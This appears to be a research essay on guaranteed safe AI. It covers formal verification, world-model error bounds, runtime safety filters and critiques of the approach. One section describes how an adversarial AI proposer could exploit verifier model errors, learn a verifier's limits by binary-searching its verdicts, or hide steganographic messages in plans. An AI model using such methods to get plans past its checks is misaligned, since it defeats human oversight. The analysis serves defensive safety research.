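They also compared four filters in 480 runs on a real arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying both successful and failed sequences. All four prevented many failures under normal conditions. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and the one from Seo and colleagues still prevented many failures, but the other two prevented few. When the camera images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) out of date, the best older filter prevented half as many failures as the new one.

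In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter from Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it often left the robot stuck because it classified so many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's method failed more often but completed more tasks. Which is better depends on how much harm a failure would do. Finishing the job matters more when only a tomato is at risk, but a robot that stops too often may be the better choice near people.

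Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the true prediction error is larger than the radius, but with their hardware settings it is close to vacuous. Over a run of $T$ steps, there is at least a 75% chance that this happens in no more than a fraction

$$0.45 + \frac{17}{T}$$

of the steps. For a run of 100 steps, that allows 62 misses. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter starts to intervene. The experiments are much better evidence for the method than the theorem is, and Cao and Bansal themselves say that it provides no formal safety guarantee.

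A more basic limit is that the method can react only to errors that have already shown up. The slippery zone gives the controller some distance in which to detect that the car is moving too fast. If the first sign of an error is the collision itself, the correction comes too late. Correction also comes too late when an AI system's plan is a single irreversible step, such as publishing a dangerous document, because there is no earlier prediction to compare with an observation.

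## What changes when an AI system can search for the errors in the model?

So far, plans have benefited from a model's errors by accident. The agents trained inside the imitation of Doom did not know that vanishing fireballs were a fault in the simulator. A more capable AI system might know what the verifier's world model assumes, notice where an assumption is false, and propose a plan because the verifier will wrongly accept it.

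### Three kinds of proposer

In most control engineering, the verifier checks a fixed controller. Engineers finish designing the controller, then measure the model's error on runs they did not use in the design. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that an estimate from held-out data is valid if the choice of what to test did not depend on those data. A fixed controller meets that condition, so uniform and average-case bounds both apply to it.

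An *optimiser* searches for plans that do well in the model, but it can't distinguish a good plan from one that does well only because of an error in the model.

An *adversarial proposer* can tell the two apart. It represents the verifier and the verifier's model, and it represents at least one part of the world more accurately than that model does. Having many safe plans available offers no protection, because the proposer can pass over 999 of them to choose the one harmful plan that the verifier will accept. Even a system that has no goal of causing harm could learn to target the verifier's errors if it is rewarded for getting plans accepted, because that is easier than finding good plans.

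| Proposer | Uniform error bound | Average-case error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller | Holds | Holds while new runs resemble the calibration runs |
| Optimiser | Holds | Holds only after a correction for the number of plans it could have chosen |
| Adversarial proposer | Holds if it is true at every point the proposer can reach, rounding errors included | Gives no protection unless something else limits the choice of plans |

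Some designs make the adversarial case more likely. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which the world model shares parameters with the policy that proposes actions, or predicts actions and their results together. They warn that shared parts can make both fail at once. Sharing also gives the policy a partial copy of the model used to check its actions.

### Errors that are rare but easy to find

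Suppose a plan consists of 30 yes-or-no choices, and a surrogate is almost exactly right about every combination except one, for which it overestimates the car's margin by 100 metres. There are about a billion combinations, so this mistake adds about a ten-millionth of a metre to the surrogate's average error. Random testing would probably take hundreds of millions of attempts to find it. But if the surrogate's output shifts slightly with each choice that matches the faulty combination, a search can find the mistake in about 30 steps by settling the choices one at a time.

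Neural networks often provide such hints, since anyone with the weights can calculate which small change to the input raises the output fastest. When there are no hints, as with a password, searching is no better than guessing. Even then, a proposer may be able to infer the error from information it already has. For example, a proposer with data showing that it is raining can tell, without searching, that a model of dry roads is wrong.

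Even a very simple optimiser, with no foresight and no information about what counts as a bug, can find many errors in a simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who breed programs or simulated creatures by copying, mutating and selecting them. One of its four categories covers cases where evolution found and exploited bugs that nobody knew about. For instance, some simulated creatures moved faster by exploiting flaws in the simulated physics.

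Recent attacks on learned world models are closer to the adversarial case, because the attacker has the model's weights and a goal. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that change each pixel of a camera image by no more than a small fixed amount. One attack makes the model mistake the scene for a different one, so a planner starts from the wrong place. Another leaves the scene recognizable but changes what the model predicts each action will do, as if "stop" meant "speed up". The second kind worries me as a warning about inspection, because the predicted scene can look normal while the predicted consequences are wrong.

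The attacker in these experiments alters the observations given to the model, not the plan that the verifier checks. An AI system could do something similar if the world model estimates the current state from a database that the system can write to, or from a camera that the system can move objects in front of.

Rathbun and colleagues also prove that the repair has to be made in the part of the model that compresses images. Like the Dreamer models, theirs compress each image into a short code before predicting. If images of two different situations get the same code, the predictor must make the same prediction for both. When the same action leads to different results in the two situations, at least one prediction is wrong, however good the predictor is. The compressing part therefore has to give the two situations different codes. Training that part on altered images made four families of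 world models considerably more robust in experiments, but this does not establish a uniform bound.

*BadWorld* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in models that generate video step by step in response to a user's controls. Altered images that look almost unchanged can make the predicted scene lose its structure or stop following the controls. A person or a monitor might well notice a collapsing scene, so this kind of failure is less useful for getting a proposer's plan accepted.

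The verifier can have errors of its own. Many verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round after every operation. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard tested image classifiers for which a verifier had certified that no sufficiently small change to a given image would alter the answer. They tried 64 images on five standard ways of running the networks, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found a change that the certificate ruled out. They did this by searching for inputs on which two scores were almost tied. Rounding matters only in such cases, so ordinary tests would hardly ever reveal the problem.

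Jia and Rinard also tried 32 near-tie images from one of the two datasets on a second verifier, which uses looser bounds, and it certified none of them. The looser bounds protected it against an attacker who could choose only the image. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network as well, the verifier wrongly certified it, and the network failed in all five implementations. Guaranteed safe AI faces the corresponding risk when the proposer helps to build the world model. For this reason, Ammann opposes fully automating that work and wants narrow AI assistants whose models people can audit.

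Jia and Rinard warn that checking a slightly larger region than necessary is not guaranteed to solve the floating-point problem. For verification to be sound, either the verifier must bound the rounding errors of the particular software and hardware that will run the network, or the network must use numbers coarse enough to eliminate rounding errors. Both remedies are possible in principle, so this problem is easier to solve than a false assumption about the world.

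People designed the search in the attacks on world models and verifiers. The results are good evidence that directed search can find errors that ordinary testing misses, but they don't measure how often an AI system would look for such errors unprompted.

### What a series of verdicts gives away

A proposer that can't see the model can still learn about it from the verifier's answers. For example, it can find the braking deceleration in the surrogate that uses 8 metres per second squared. It submits plans to brake from 20 metres per second at distances between 0 and 50 metres from the lorry, and halves the remaining range after each answer. Seven answers locate the verifier's limit, 25 metres, to within 0.4 metres. The formula $v^2/2a$ then gives the model's deceleration. If the proposer also has the true figure for the wet road, 4, it can work out that every plan to brake between 25 and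 50 metres from the lorry will pass verification and end in a crash.

Other errors are accidents of the data. Suppose a verifier runs each plan against $n$ recorded traffic situations, drawn at random, and accepts it if it rarely fails. For any plan fixed in advance, let $\beta$ be the largest chance that the recordings are misleading about it. After $k$ accept-or-reject answers there are at most $2^k$ possible histories, and each leads to one next plan. Dwork and colleagues add up the risks over all the histories, which gives

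$$P(\text{the recordings mislead about the plan actually chosen}) \le 2^k\beta.$$

To measure the plan's failure rate to within $\tau$, with a risk of at most $\delta$ of being misled, it is therefore enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta) + k\ln 2}{2\tau^2}.$$

With $\tau$ and $\delta$ both at 1%, the verifier needs about 26,500 recordings for a plan fixed in advance. Each earlier answer adds about 3,500, so after 1,000 answers it needs about 3.5 million. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, describes a method whose data needs grow only with the square root of the number of questions. For arbitrary statistical questions, no computationally efficient method can do much better.

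The danger exists even without an adversary. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst who looks for variables that predict a label, checks them on held-out data, and combines the 500 best into a classifier. The labels were random, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate. But the analyst's classifier appeared to be more than 63% accurate on the held-out data, because the analyst had already used those data to choose the variables.

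One bit of feedback per attempt is enough to do this deliberately. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine-learning competitions, in which participants submit answers and see a score on hidden data. A participant can submit random answers, keep those that score above chance, and combine them by majority vote. After $k$ submissions, this method inflates the score on $n$ hidden answers by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions against 4,000 hidden answers make guesswork look about 61% accurate.

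Yet Blum and Hardt found little of this inflation in a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions. They suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their previous best learn very little about the hidden data. A verifier's record with well-meaning users may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work against a proposer that deliberately collects the verifier's answers.

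### Stopping once a plan is good enough

Dalrymple and colleagues require a safety specification that a system can satisfy completely, "to relieve optimisation pressure". If a system only has to keep a risk below a limit, it can stop searching once it meets that limit, whereas having to make the risk as small as possible would always give it a reason to continue.

This helps against an optimiser if its task also has a stopping point. A car that must minimise its journey time subject to the verifier's approval will brake as late as the model allows, 25 metres from the lorry, and will crash if the true deceleration is 7 m/s² instead of the modelled 8. A car that takes the first acceptable plan might start to brake at 45 metres, which is safe for any deceleration above about 4.5 m/s². Both cars have the same specification, but the first brakes as late as the model permits because it also has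 to minimise journey time.

An adversarial proposer has no reason to submit an ordinary plan if a harmful one would also be accepted and would serve it better. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in for harm can work well in normal situations but fail once a strong planner optimises against it.

### Limiting the number of proposals

A limit on the number of proposals is most effective if the process ends at the first acceptance. Until then, every answer is a rejection, so the proposer could have listed all its proposals in advance. The chance of wrongly accepting any of $m$ unsafe plans is therefore at most $m\beta$. With 20 proposals and a $\beta$ of one in 10,000, the bound is 0.2%.

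A gate that has to approve plans all day can't stop after approving the first one. It could hand over to people after, say, three rejections. For 100 proposals, this leaves at most about 167,000 possible histories, compared with about $10^{30}$ if any mixture of answers is allowed. To keep the risk for a given plan under 1%, the verifier's $\beta$ must still be below one in 16 million.

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is the Ladder, an algorithm that reveals less by publishing a new score only if it clearly beats the participant's previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that this protection fails if a participant can open a new account for each submission. It also estimates that an error of 0.01 requires a million samples. An AI system can likewise run many copies of itself, and its developers may train a successor on records of past verdicts, so a limit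 on proposals would have to count those from all copies and successors together.

Even a strict limit protects only against errors that arise by chance in the data. It doesn't help if no recording comes from a wet road, because $\beta$ for a late-braking plan is then close to 1. It also doesn't help if the proposer already has the model, because the proposer can search it privately and submit a single plan. But keeping the model secret would stop outsiders from inspecting its assumptions.

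### Random choice and short menus

Another defence is to choose at random among acceptable plans, so that the proposer can't decide which one the system carries out. This fails if the proposer also writes the list of plans, because it can fill the list with harmful plans that all pass verification.

Suppose a separate generator draws the plans, from the same distribution that engineers used for calibration. If a share $\alpha$ of all drawn plans is unsafe but accepted, and the verifier accepts a share $a$ overall, then the chance that a randomly chosen accepted plan is unsafe is

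$$\frac{\alpha}{a}.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.1% and the verifier accepts a fraction $a$ = 10% of plans, the risk is 1%. If it accepts only 0.1% of plans, the risk could be 100%. Choosing plans at random therefore restores an average-case guarantee for easy tasks, where many plans are acceptable. It does little for the hard tasks that people would most want a capable AI system to solve, because a random generator would hardly ever produce an acceptable plan.

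A short list of actions is more dependable. Dwork and colleagues note that if there are enough data to make valid estimates for everything in a limited class, it doesn't matter how someone chooses from that class. For a cooling system with 20 settings, measuring every failure rate to within one percentage point, with a 1% risk that any estimate is further off, takes about 41,500 runs per setting, or 830,000 in total. That is feasible for a machine that engineers can run cheaply. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{400}$ strings of 100 words, and nobody can try each of them on people.

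Engineers also have to account for the circumstances in which each setting on the menu could be used. A cooling setting that fails in one situation in 1,000 is dangerous if the proposer can wait for that situation and then choose it. Against an adversarial proposer, engineers need a bound for every setting in every state the system may enter, so they again need a uniform error bound. They may well get one if there are few settings and the state consists of a few temperatures.

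### Leaving the proposer one bit

Critics have also objected that a highly intelligent system could hide harmful effects in a solution that passes verification, for example through steganography (concealing a message in something that looks innocent). Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that the verifier should prove the solution unique as well as correct. The AI system can then only give the one right answer or decline to answer, so it controls at most one bit. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, Ammann suggests limiting the entropy of the choice, roughly the number of bits the system can encode in it.

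This is a strong answer for problems with a single solution, such as sorting a list. But most plans contain details that the specification leaves open, such as the order of two deliveries. Thirty such details with two options each can carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one plan in a billion. People can make the solution unique by asking for the cheapest acceptable plan and adding a rule for ties, but the verifier must then prove that no cheaper plan exists, which is usually much harder than checking one plan.

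Asking for the fastest plan also brings back the optimiser's problem. If late braking saves time, the unique fastest plan is to brake 25 metres from the lorry, and the car crashes on a wet road even though the plan contains no hidden message. Selecting the plan with the largest safety margin would be better, since it at least moves the choice away from the edge. But requiring a unique solution only limits the proposer's influence, and if the model is faulty, that solution can still be harmful.

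The one-bit limit also applies to each question separately, so a system that chooses when to decline can send 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions. The budget therefore has to cover the whole period of use. Ammann intends the proposal only for AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. A system that could do so might understand effects of its plans that no human modeller had considered.

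## Can a world model cover effects that nobody thought to model?

Modellers can also miss effects that involve no new physics. London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge over the Thames, opened on June 10, 2000. It swayed alarmingly from side to side under the first crowds and closed two days later. When a deck moves sideways, people adjust their steps to keep their balance, which pushes the deck further in the direction it is already moving. Engineers at Arup, which had engineered the bridge, measured these pushes and found that they grew roughly in proportion to the deck's sideways speed. The design codes of the time left out this effect, although Japanese engineers had published a similar case in 1993.

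The walkers and the deck formed a closed loop, with the walkers as a controller that nobody had designed. Let $x$ be the deck's sideways displacement, $m$ its mass, $c$ its damping and $s$ its stiffness. If the walkers are an outside disturbance $F$, then

$$m\ddot x + c\dot x + s x = F.$$

As long as $F$ stays below some limit, the damping keeps the sway below a limit too. An engineer who is unsure about $F$ can double it and get a sway limit twice as large. But if each of $N$ walkers pushes with a force $k\dot x$, the equation becomes

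$$m\ddot x + (c - Nk)\,\dot x + s x = 0.$$

The sway dies away if there are fewer than $c/k$ walkers. With more, the bracket is negative, and the slightest sway keeps growing until people stop walking or grab the handrail. Nobody could have predicted this by doubling $F$, because the equation had the wrong form.

### Errors that no bound covers

An error bound can absorb some of what a model leaves out. Let $h$ stand for everything missing from the model, so that the real next state is $f(x,u,h)$. The uniform error bound then has to be

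$$\|f(x,u,h) - \hat f(x,u)\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } (x,u) \text{ in } D \text{ and every } h \text{ that can occur}.$$

For a drone in the wind, engineers can often establish this without a model of the weather. They only need to know how far the strongest gust they allow it to fly in can push it in one step. The difficulty is covering every $h$ that can occur, because measurements include only the values $h$ had during recording. This is why a surrogate trained on dry roads did not account for wet ones.

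A larger $\varepsilon$ doesn't help if the harm falls on something outside the state. Suppose engineers prove that a delivery drone stays within half a metre of its path. The drone does, but the air from its rotors knocks a cyclist off the road. The guarantee was true, and the model's error was zero because it predicted the drone's position perfectly. The state contained only the drone, so nobody had defined an error for the cyclist.

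For an AI system that deals with the public, most of the possible harm may come from effects that nobody thought to model. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, considers a proof that a chatbot's answers can't be used to misinform people. The person who receives an answer may post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to someone anywhere in the world. Dickson points out that the modeller wouldn't know which parts of the world, or whose minds, to include. Allowing only accurate answers wouldn't prevent misinformation either, since a real photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

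The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues add that it should overapproximate them conservatively "if feasible". An engineer with a poor surrogate can write down the error $f - \hat f$ and start measuring it, but nobody can yet say what the state $x$ is for the chatbot. Someone could add people on the ground to the drone's state and require a minimum distance from them, while the chatbot's developers would first have to find out who is affected.

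### Building things to fit the model

Control engineers rarely try to list everything that could affect a machine. They manage without such a list because they also design the machine and decide where people may use it. Edward Lee's *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015) starts from much the same point as Brian Cantwell Smith, that a claim about a system's safety is a claim about a model. But Lee distinguishes two ways of using models. A scientist looks for a model that fits a given thing and blames the model for any mismatch, whereas an engineer often builds a thing to fit a model and treats a mismatch as a fault in the thing.

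Computer chips are the most successful example. Chip designers' logic treats every signal as a 0 or a 1 that changes on the tick of a clock, although real voltages rise and fall gradually and vary with temperature. Manufacturers make chips behave as the logic assumes by following design rules, running the clock slowly enough for the voltages to settle, and throwing away chips that fail tests.

Arup repaired the Millennium Bridge in a similar way. Its engineers fitted dozens of dampers, which raised $c$ until a full crowd could no longer drive the sway, and the bridge reopened in February 2002. They needed a figure for $k$, but they didn't have to predict how any particular person would walk. The repair made a simple model of the bridge accurate again, but someone first had to discover what was wrong with the model.

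According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but later theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They use these figures to argue for quantitative safety standards in AI. The figures also fit Lee's point, since part of the improvement presumably came from engineers building the kinds of bridges that the theory covers. The Millennium Bridge, with its unusually shallow cables, departed from what engineers were used to.

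A machine that fits its model when new won't fit it forever. Brake pads wear down and disks corrode, as one did in the tests by Lützow and colleagues. Garages and airlines replace parts on a schedule partly to keep the assumptions in the original safety analysis true. Keeping them true is harder for AI systems that depend on other companies' software, because a supplier can change a service overnight without telling anyone who has modelled it.

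The remaining method is to restrict where the guarantee applies. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of automatic emergency braking, which uses a simple sensor and a standard model of how vehicles move. They consider strong assurance feasible if the operating domain is something like forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. But they point out that sudden braking can cause a collision from behind. Restricting the domain to forward collisions excludes the driver behind, so even one of the best cases for verification leaves out someone the system can affect.

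Some AI deployments could satisfy the same conditions, mainly those in which people have built the surroundings as well as the AI system. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes one such project, Keystone, which ARIA funds under its redirected programme. Keystone aims to produce software for running large language models, with machine-checked guarantees that the software is correct. Several customers' queries often share one graphics processor, so a failure to keep them apart could be very serious. Programmers write the rules that separate the customers, and they can rewrite a program that doesn't fit the model. The effects outside the proof are mostly physical, such as information leaking through the timing of responses. Fenced-off warehouse robots and data-centre cooling are also plausible candidates.

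General-purpose models fail these conditions because their developers, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, don't know where people will deploy them and so can't anticipate the hazards. The size of the networks has little to do with it. A language model's effects may be easy to cover when it can only choose among 20 cooling settings, but impossible to cover when the same model answers letters from the public. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a guarantee is possible for a particular deployment than for a model in general.

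### How far the objections go

Dickson objects that formal verification won't give strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, at least in the near term. At best, it may give guarantees about "rough approximations of such behavior, over short periods of time." He cites the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures inside its software, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave about four fifths of the risk.

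Dickson makes the same argument about biology. He says that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a minimal cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Measuring a body in enough detail to start such a simulation would also be an enormous task.

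In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used tool for testing software, objects that a world model moves the problem without solving it, because someone who distrusted the AI system now has to be convinced that the model matches the world. He would rather have people list the threats that worry them and explain why each would or wouldn't be a problem. He also stresses that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. Biologists had recently found RNA in the human gut that assembles itself into regular shapes, and they had little idea what it was doing. A model built before that discovery would have omitted the RNA because nobody knew it existed, and checking the model for mistakes wouldn't have revealed the omission.

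Ammann replies to both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model has to be sound but needn't be exact. A model whose only claim is that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature, and that claim may be all the safety specification needs. For the same reason, a model needn't start from complete measurements. For the virus example, Ammann proposes checking every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus can't infect people, and nobody has to simulate a body. A virus with 10 proteins and a list of 5,000 surface proteins would make 50,000 pairs to check, which would be a hard chemistry project but a far smaller one than simulating 36 trillion cells.

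This is a good answer to the demand for precision, though Ammann acknowledges that the check would also reject some useful gene therapies that have to enter human cells. It is a less convincing answer to the problem of missing mechanisms. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA, so the sequence wouldn't have to enter a cell as a virus would. A sequence could also make a virus that attacks wheat. The check is conservative about infection through the cell surface, but it doesn't cover other routes to harm unless someone has thought of them.

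Ammann's other example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, trained in a simulator. The hardest part to model was the contact between the soft rubber and the ball, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. But as Ammann says, it has no certified error bound, so the example supports her claim that useful abstractions exist but doesn't show that anyone can prove them sound. In a comment under her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that models can feasibly be sound and still rule out something useful, and asks for a demonstration.

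Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, takes a different approach, closer to Lee's. He aims to design systems whose safety people can verify, which is much easier than verifying whatever already exists. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed DNA synthesis machines that come with safety proofs, and Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean that a machine would have to prove each sequence harmless. Omohundro replies that he and Tegmark meant something simpler, in which a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences and a verified gatekeeper would stop the machine from making anything else.

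The proof then concerns a machine that engineers can build to fit the proof, and no model of the human body is necessary. This is a much stronger proposal than the one Hatfield-Dodds attacked. The biological uncertainty remains, though, because the board has to judge each sequence and consider what happens after the machine delivers it. If a buyer can join several harmless fragments into a harmful whole, the machine can obey its specification every time and still contribute to a disaster. The board can ban fragments that are dangerous in combination, but only if it thinks of the combinations.

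Proponents also want to ground models in known physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. This is a good answer to the worry that an unknown law of nature will invalidate the proof, but it doesn't help much with effects that follow known laws and are missing from the model. The people walking on the Millennium Bridge obeyed the laws of physics, but the designers would still have had to include the walkers' reactions to the sway in their model.

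The 2024 paper's most general reply is that every way of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong. The paper adds that if nobody can build a world model good enough to show that a system is safe, then presumably nobody can ensure its safety by other means either. The first claim is true, and it counts against critics who compare guaranteed safe AI with an imaginary method that has no assumptions. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) similarly argues that a proof's limits make it meaningful, because people can inspect them.

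The second part doesn't follow. A hospital that tries an AI system on one ward, and can return to its old procedures, assumes that any harm will become visible and can be undone. Either assumption could be wrong, but neither requires a list of all possible harms. Different methods rely on different assumptions, and for some uses the assumption that the model is complete may be the hardest to defend.

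Recent work weakens Dickson's prediction that major AI help with verification against significant AI threats would come only with superintelligence, if at all. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Tom Smith, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used an AI model to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 libraries. But Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs. He thought modelling and specification were much harder, and the evidence still mostly supports him on that. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when researchers translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are usually well formed but often don't capture the intended meaning.

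Ammann and Hatfield-Dodds disagree less about scope than the tone of their exchange suggests. Ammann doesn't consider the approach promising for chatbots, or for problems that depend on individual behavior where there are too few people for their differences to average out. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe such closed domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but point to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann's best response is that verified infrastructure would limit the damage a dangerous AI system could do, even if nobody could verify the system itself. That is a good reason to do the work, but it wouldn't guarantee that the AI system is safe.

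### How uncertainty makes a guarantee vacuous

A power grid is a good place to see what it costs to be honest about people. Suppose an AI system sets hourly prices for 1,000 households, each with an electric car that charges at 7 kilowatts. The local transformer can carry 3,000 kilowatts, so it overloads if 429 or more cars charge at once. The transformer itself obeys well-known physics. The question is what to assume about the households:

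| Assumption about each household | Highest possible chance of overload |
|---|---|
| Charges with probability 0.3, independently of the others | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| Charges with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4, independently | About 3% |
| Charges with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5, independently | Almost 100% |
| Charges with probability 0.3, but perhaps at the same time as others | About 70% |
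| May do anything | 100% |

The first guarantee looks very strong because independent choices average out. If the probability can range from 0.2 to 0.4, the verifier has to use 0.4, which brings the expected number of charging cars to 400. If the range extends to 0.5, the expected number rises to 500, well above the limit, and the guarantee is vacuous.

In the fourth row, each household still charges 30% of the time, so 300 cars are charging on average. But all the households see the same price and may respond to it together. In the worst case, 429 cars charge at once about 70% of the time and none charge the rest of the time, which gives the same average. People's behaviour evens out in large groups only if they don't all react to the same thing. Pedestrians on the Millennium Bridge all reacted to the swaying deck, and here the AI system's own prices could make households charge at the same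 time.

An engineer can restore a useful guarantee by limiting each charger to 3 kilowatts. Their total draw then can't exceed 3,000 kilowatts, so the proof doesn't depend on predicting what households do, but charging a car takes more than twice as long. The proof also covers only the chargers, so the transformer can still overload if households install heat pumps that nobody included in the model.

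The last row of the table uses *nondeterminism*, as Julian and Kochenderfer did for the pilot: the model lists possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues favour it for people because an accurate model of a person would itself amount to a general AI system, and people could hardly expect to read it. The second and third rows use *imprecise probability*, which replaces a single probability distribution by a set of them. The verifier reports the worst result over the set:

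$$\overline P(\text{harm}) = \max_{P \in \mathcal P} P(\text{harm}).$$

A modeller can choose any set of probability distributions, from a single distribution, which is ordinary probability, to the set of all distributions, which represents complete ignorance. In between, the modeller could specify how often people charge their cars but not whether they charge them at the same time.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism*, which extends this idea to agents that learn. An ordinary Bayesian agent starts with a list of complete theories, each giving a probability for everything the agent might observe. Its usual guarantees assume that one of these theories is true, but the real world is too complicated for any theory on a practical list to be true in every detail. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, such as all those in which a temperature stays below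 50 degrees. This hypothesis leaves everything else open, so it can be true even if nobody has a complete theory. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case. According to Ammann, ARIA's programme has funded work on a modelling language with such features.

All of these methods let a modeller express uncertainty about a quantity that is in the model. The true behaviour still has to lie within the chosen set. A larger set is more likely to contain it, but the worst case also gets worse. If a plan is acceptable only when the bound is small, the verifier may reject every plan except one that switches all the chargers off.

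*Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that no current approach to verifying the plans of language-model agents is sound, complete and scalable while also accounting for what instructions mean and keeping the agent useful. In one study it covers, blocking most of the individually unsafe actions of an agent that handles transactions didn't reliably result in the agent completing tasks safely. Caution can therefore limit what an agent gets done even in systems much less ambitious than a certified general AI.

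Language is the hardest case. A commenter under Ammann's post asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another suggested, partly in jest, assuming that people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than $N$ bits, letting the AI system communicate one bit per use, and allowing at most $N$ uses. That commenter conceded that nobody knows a good value for $N$ and that the system could leak more bits through its response time. Such a system might be useful for checking theorems, but it could not hold a conversation.

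### Keeping the theories that evidence hasn't ruled out

A verifier can use evidence to narrow down a set of theories instead of choosing the set in advance. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) start with many theories of the world and give each a prior probability, which is its probability before any evidence. Each observation raises the probability of the theories that predicted it well and lowers that of the others. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

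The true theory can lose probability through bad luck, but only within limits. Let $w_t$ be its posterior probability after $t$ observations. If the observations follow the true theory, the expected value of $1/w_t$ never increases, and an inequality due to the mathematician Jean Ville then gives

$$\Pr\big(w_t \ge \delta\,w_0 \text{ at every step } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

If $\delta$ is 1%, there is at most a 1% chance that the true theory's probability ever drops below a hundredth of its prior value. The verifier can therefore keep every theory whose current probability is at least $\delta w_0$ and use the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the real risk is never higher than this.

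Suppose three theories about the households remain:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of overload |
|---|---|---|
| Households choose independently | 95% | Almost zero |
| Neighbours sometimes copy each other | 4.95% | 1% |
| A price that nobody has tried makes everyone charge at once | 0.05% | 100% |

If the true theory had a prior probability of at least 10%, the cutoff for $\delta$ = 1% is 0.1%, so the verifier drops the last theory and reports a risk of at most 1%. But if the modellers can only say that the true theory had a prior of at least 1%, perhaps because they started with many more candidates, the cutoff is 0.01%. The last theory then stays in, and the bound rises to 100% even though the grid hasn't changed.

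The method also requires the true theory to be among the candidates. If every theory of a bridge treats walkers as an outside disturbance, data from quiet days will make the best of these theories look more and more certain, but none of them will predict how a crowd affects the bridge. Adding a catch-all theory that something else may happen doesn't solve this. If it predicts harm with certainty and stays above the cutoff, the bound is vacuous, and if it predicts a small risk, that number is a guess. Calculating the exact posterior over a large number of theories is also infeasible, so an actual system would have to approximate it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect more computing to improve such approximations, but the error at any given moment would need its own bound.

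Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter turn the difficulty of ruling out strange theories to their advantage. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), they describe an idealized agent that works like this:

1. Rank all the candidate world models by their posterior probability.
2. Keep the most probable ones until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 99.99%.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst of the models it has kept.
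4. At any step, the agent may hand over to a mentor, who is either a person or an existing policy that people consider safe.

Suppose that some type of event, such as a region-wide blackout, has never happened. An altered model could match the true one except that all reward stops forever once such an event occurs. Both models have predicted every past observation equally well, so evidence can't favour one over the other. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it keeps the altered model and avoids causing a blackout. The same argument applies to other unprecedented events that are reasonably simple to describe, so the designers don't have to list them.

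This approach deals more directly than any other in this debate with effects that nobody thought of. Cohen and Hutter prove that, if the class of models is rich enough, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will with high probability never cause an unprecedented event of this kind. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that it asks for help less and less often.

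The agent is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run in full, and its candidates must again include the true model. The proof covers only unprecedented harms, so if the mentor has already caused a kind of harm without noticing, the agent may repeat it. The argument for avoiding the first regional blackout also applies to the first use of a new vaccine. The agent would leave both to the mentor, even if people had built it to find treatments that no doctor had tried.

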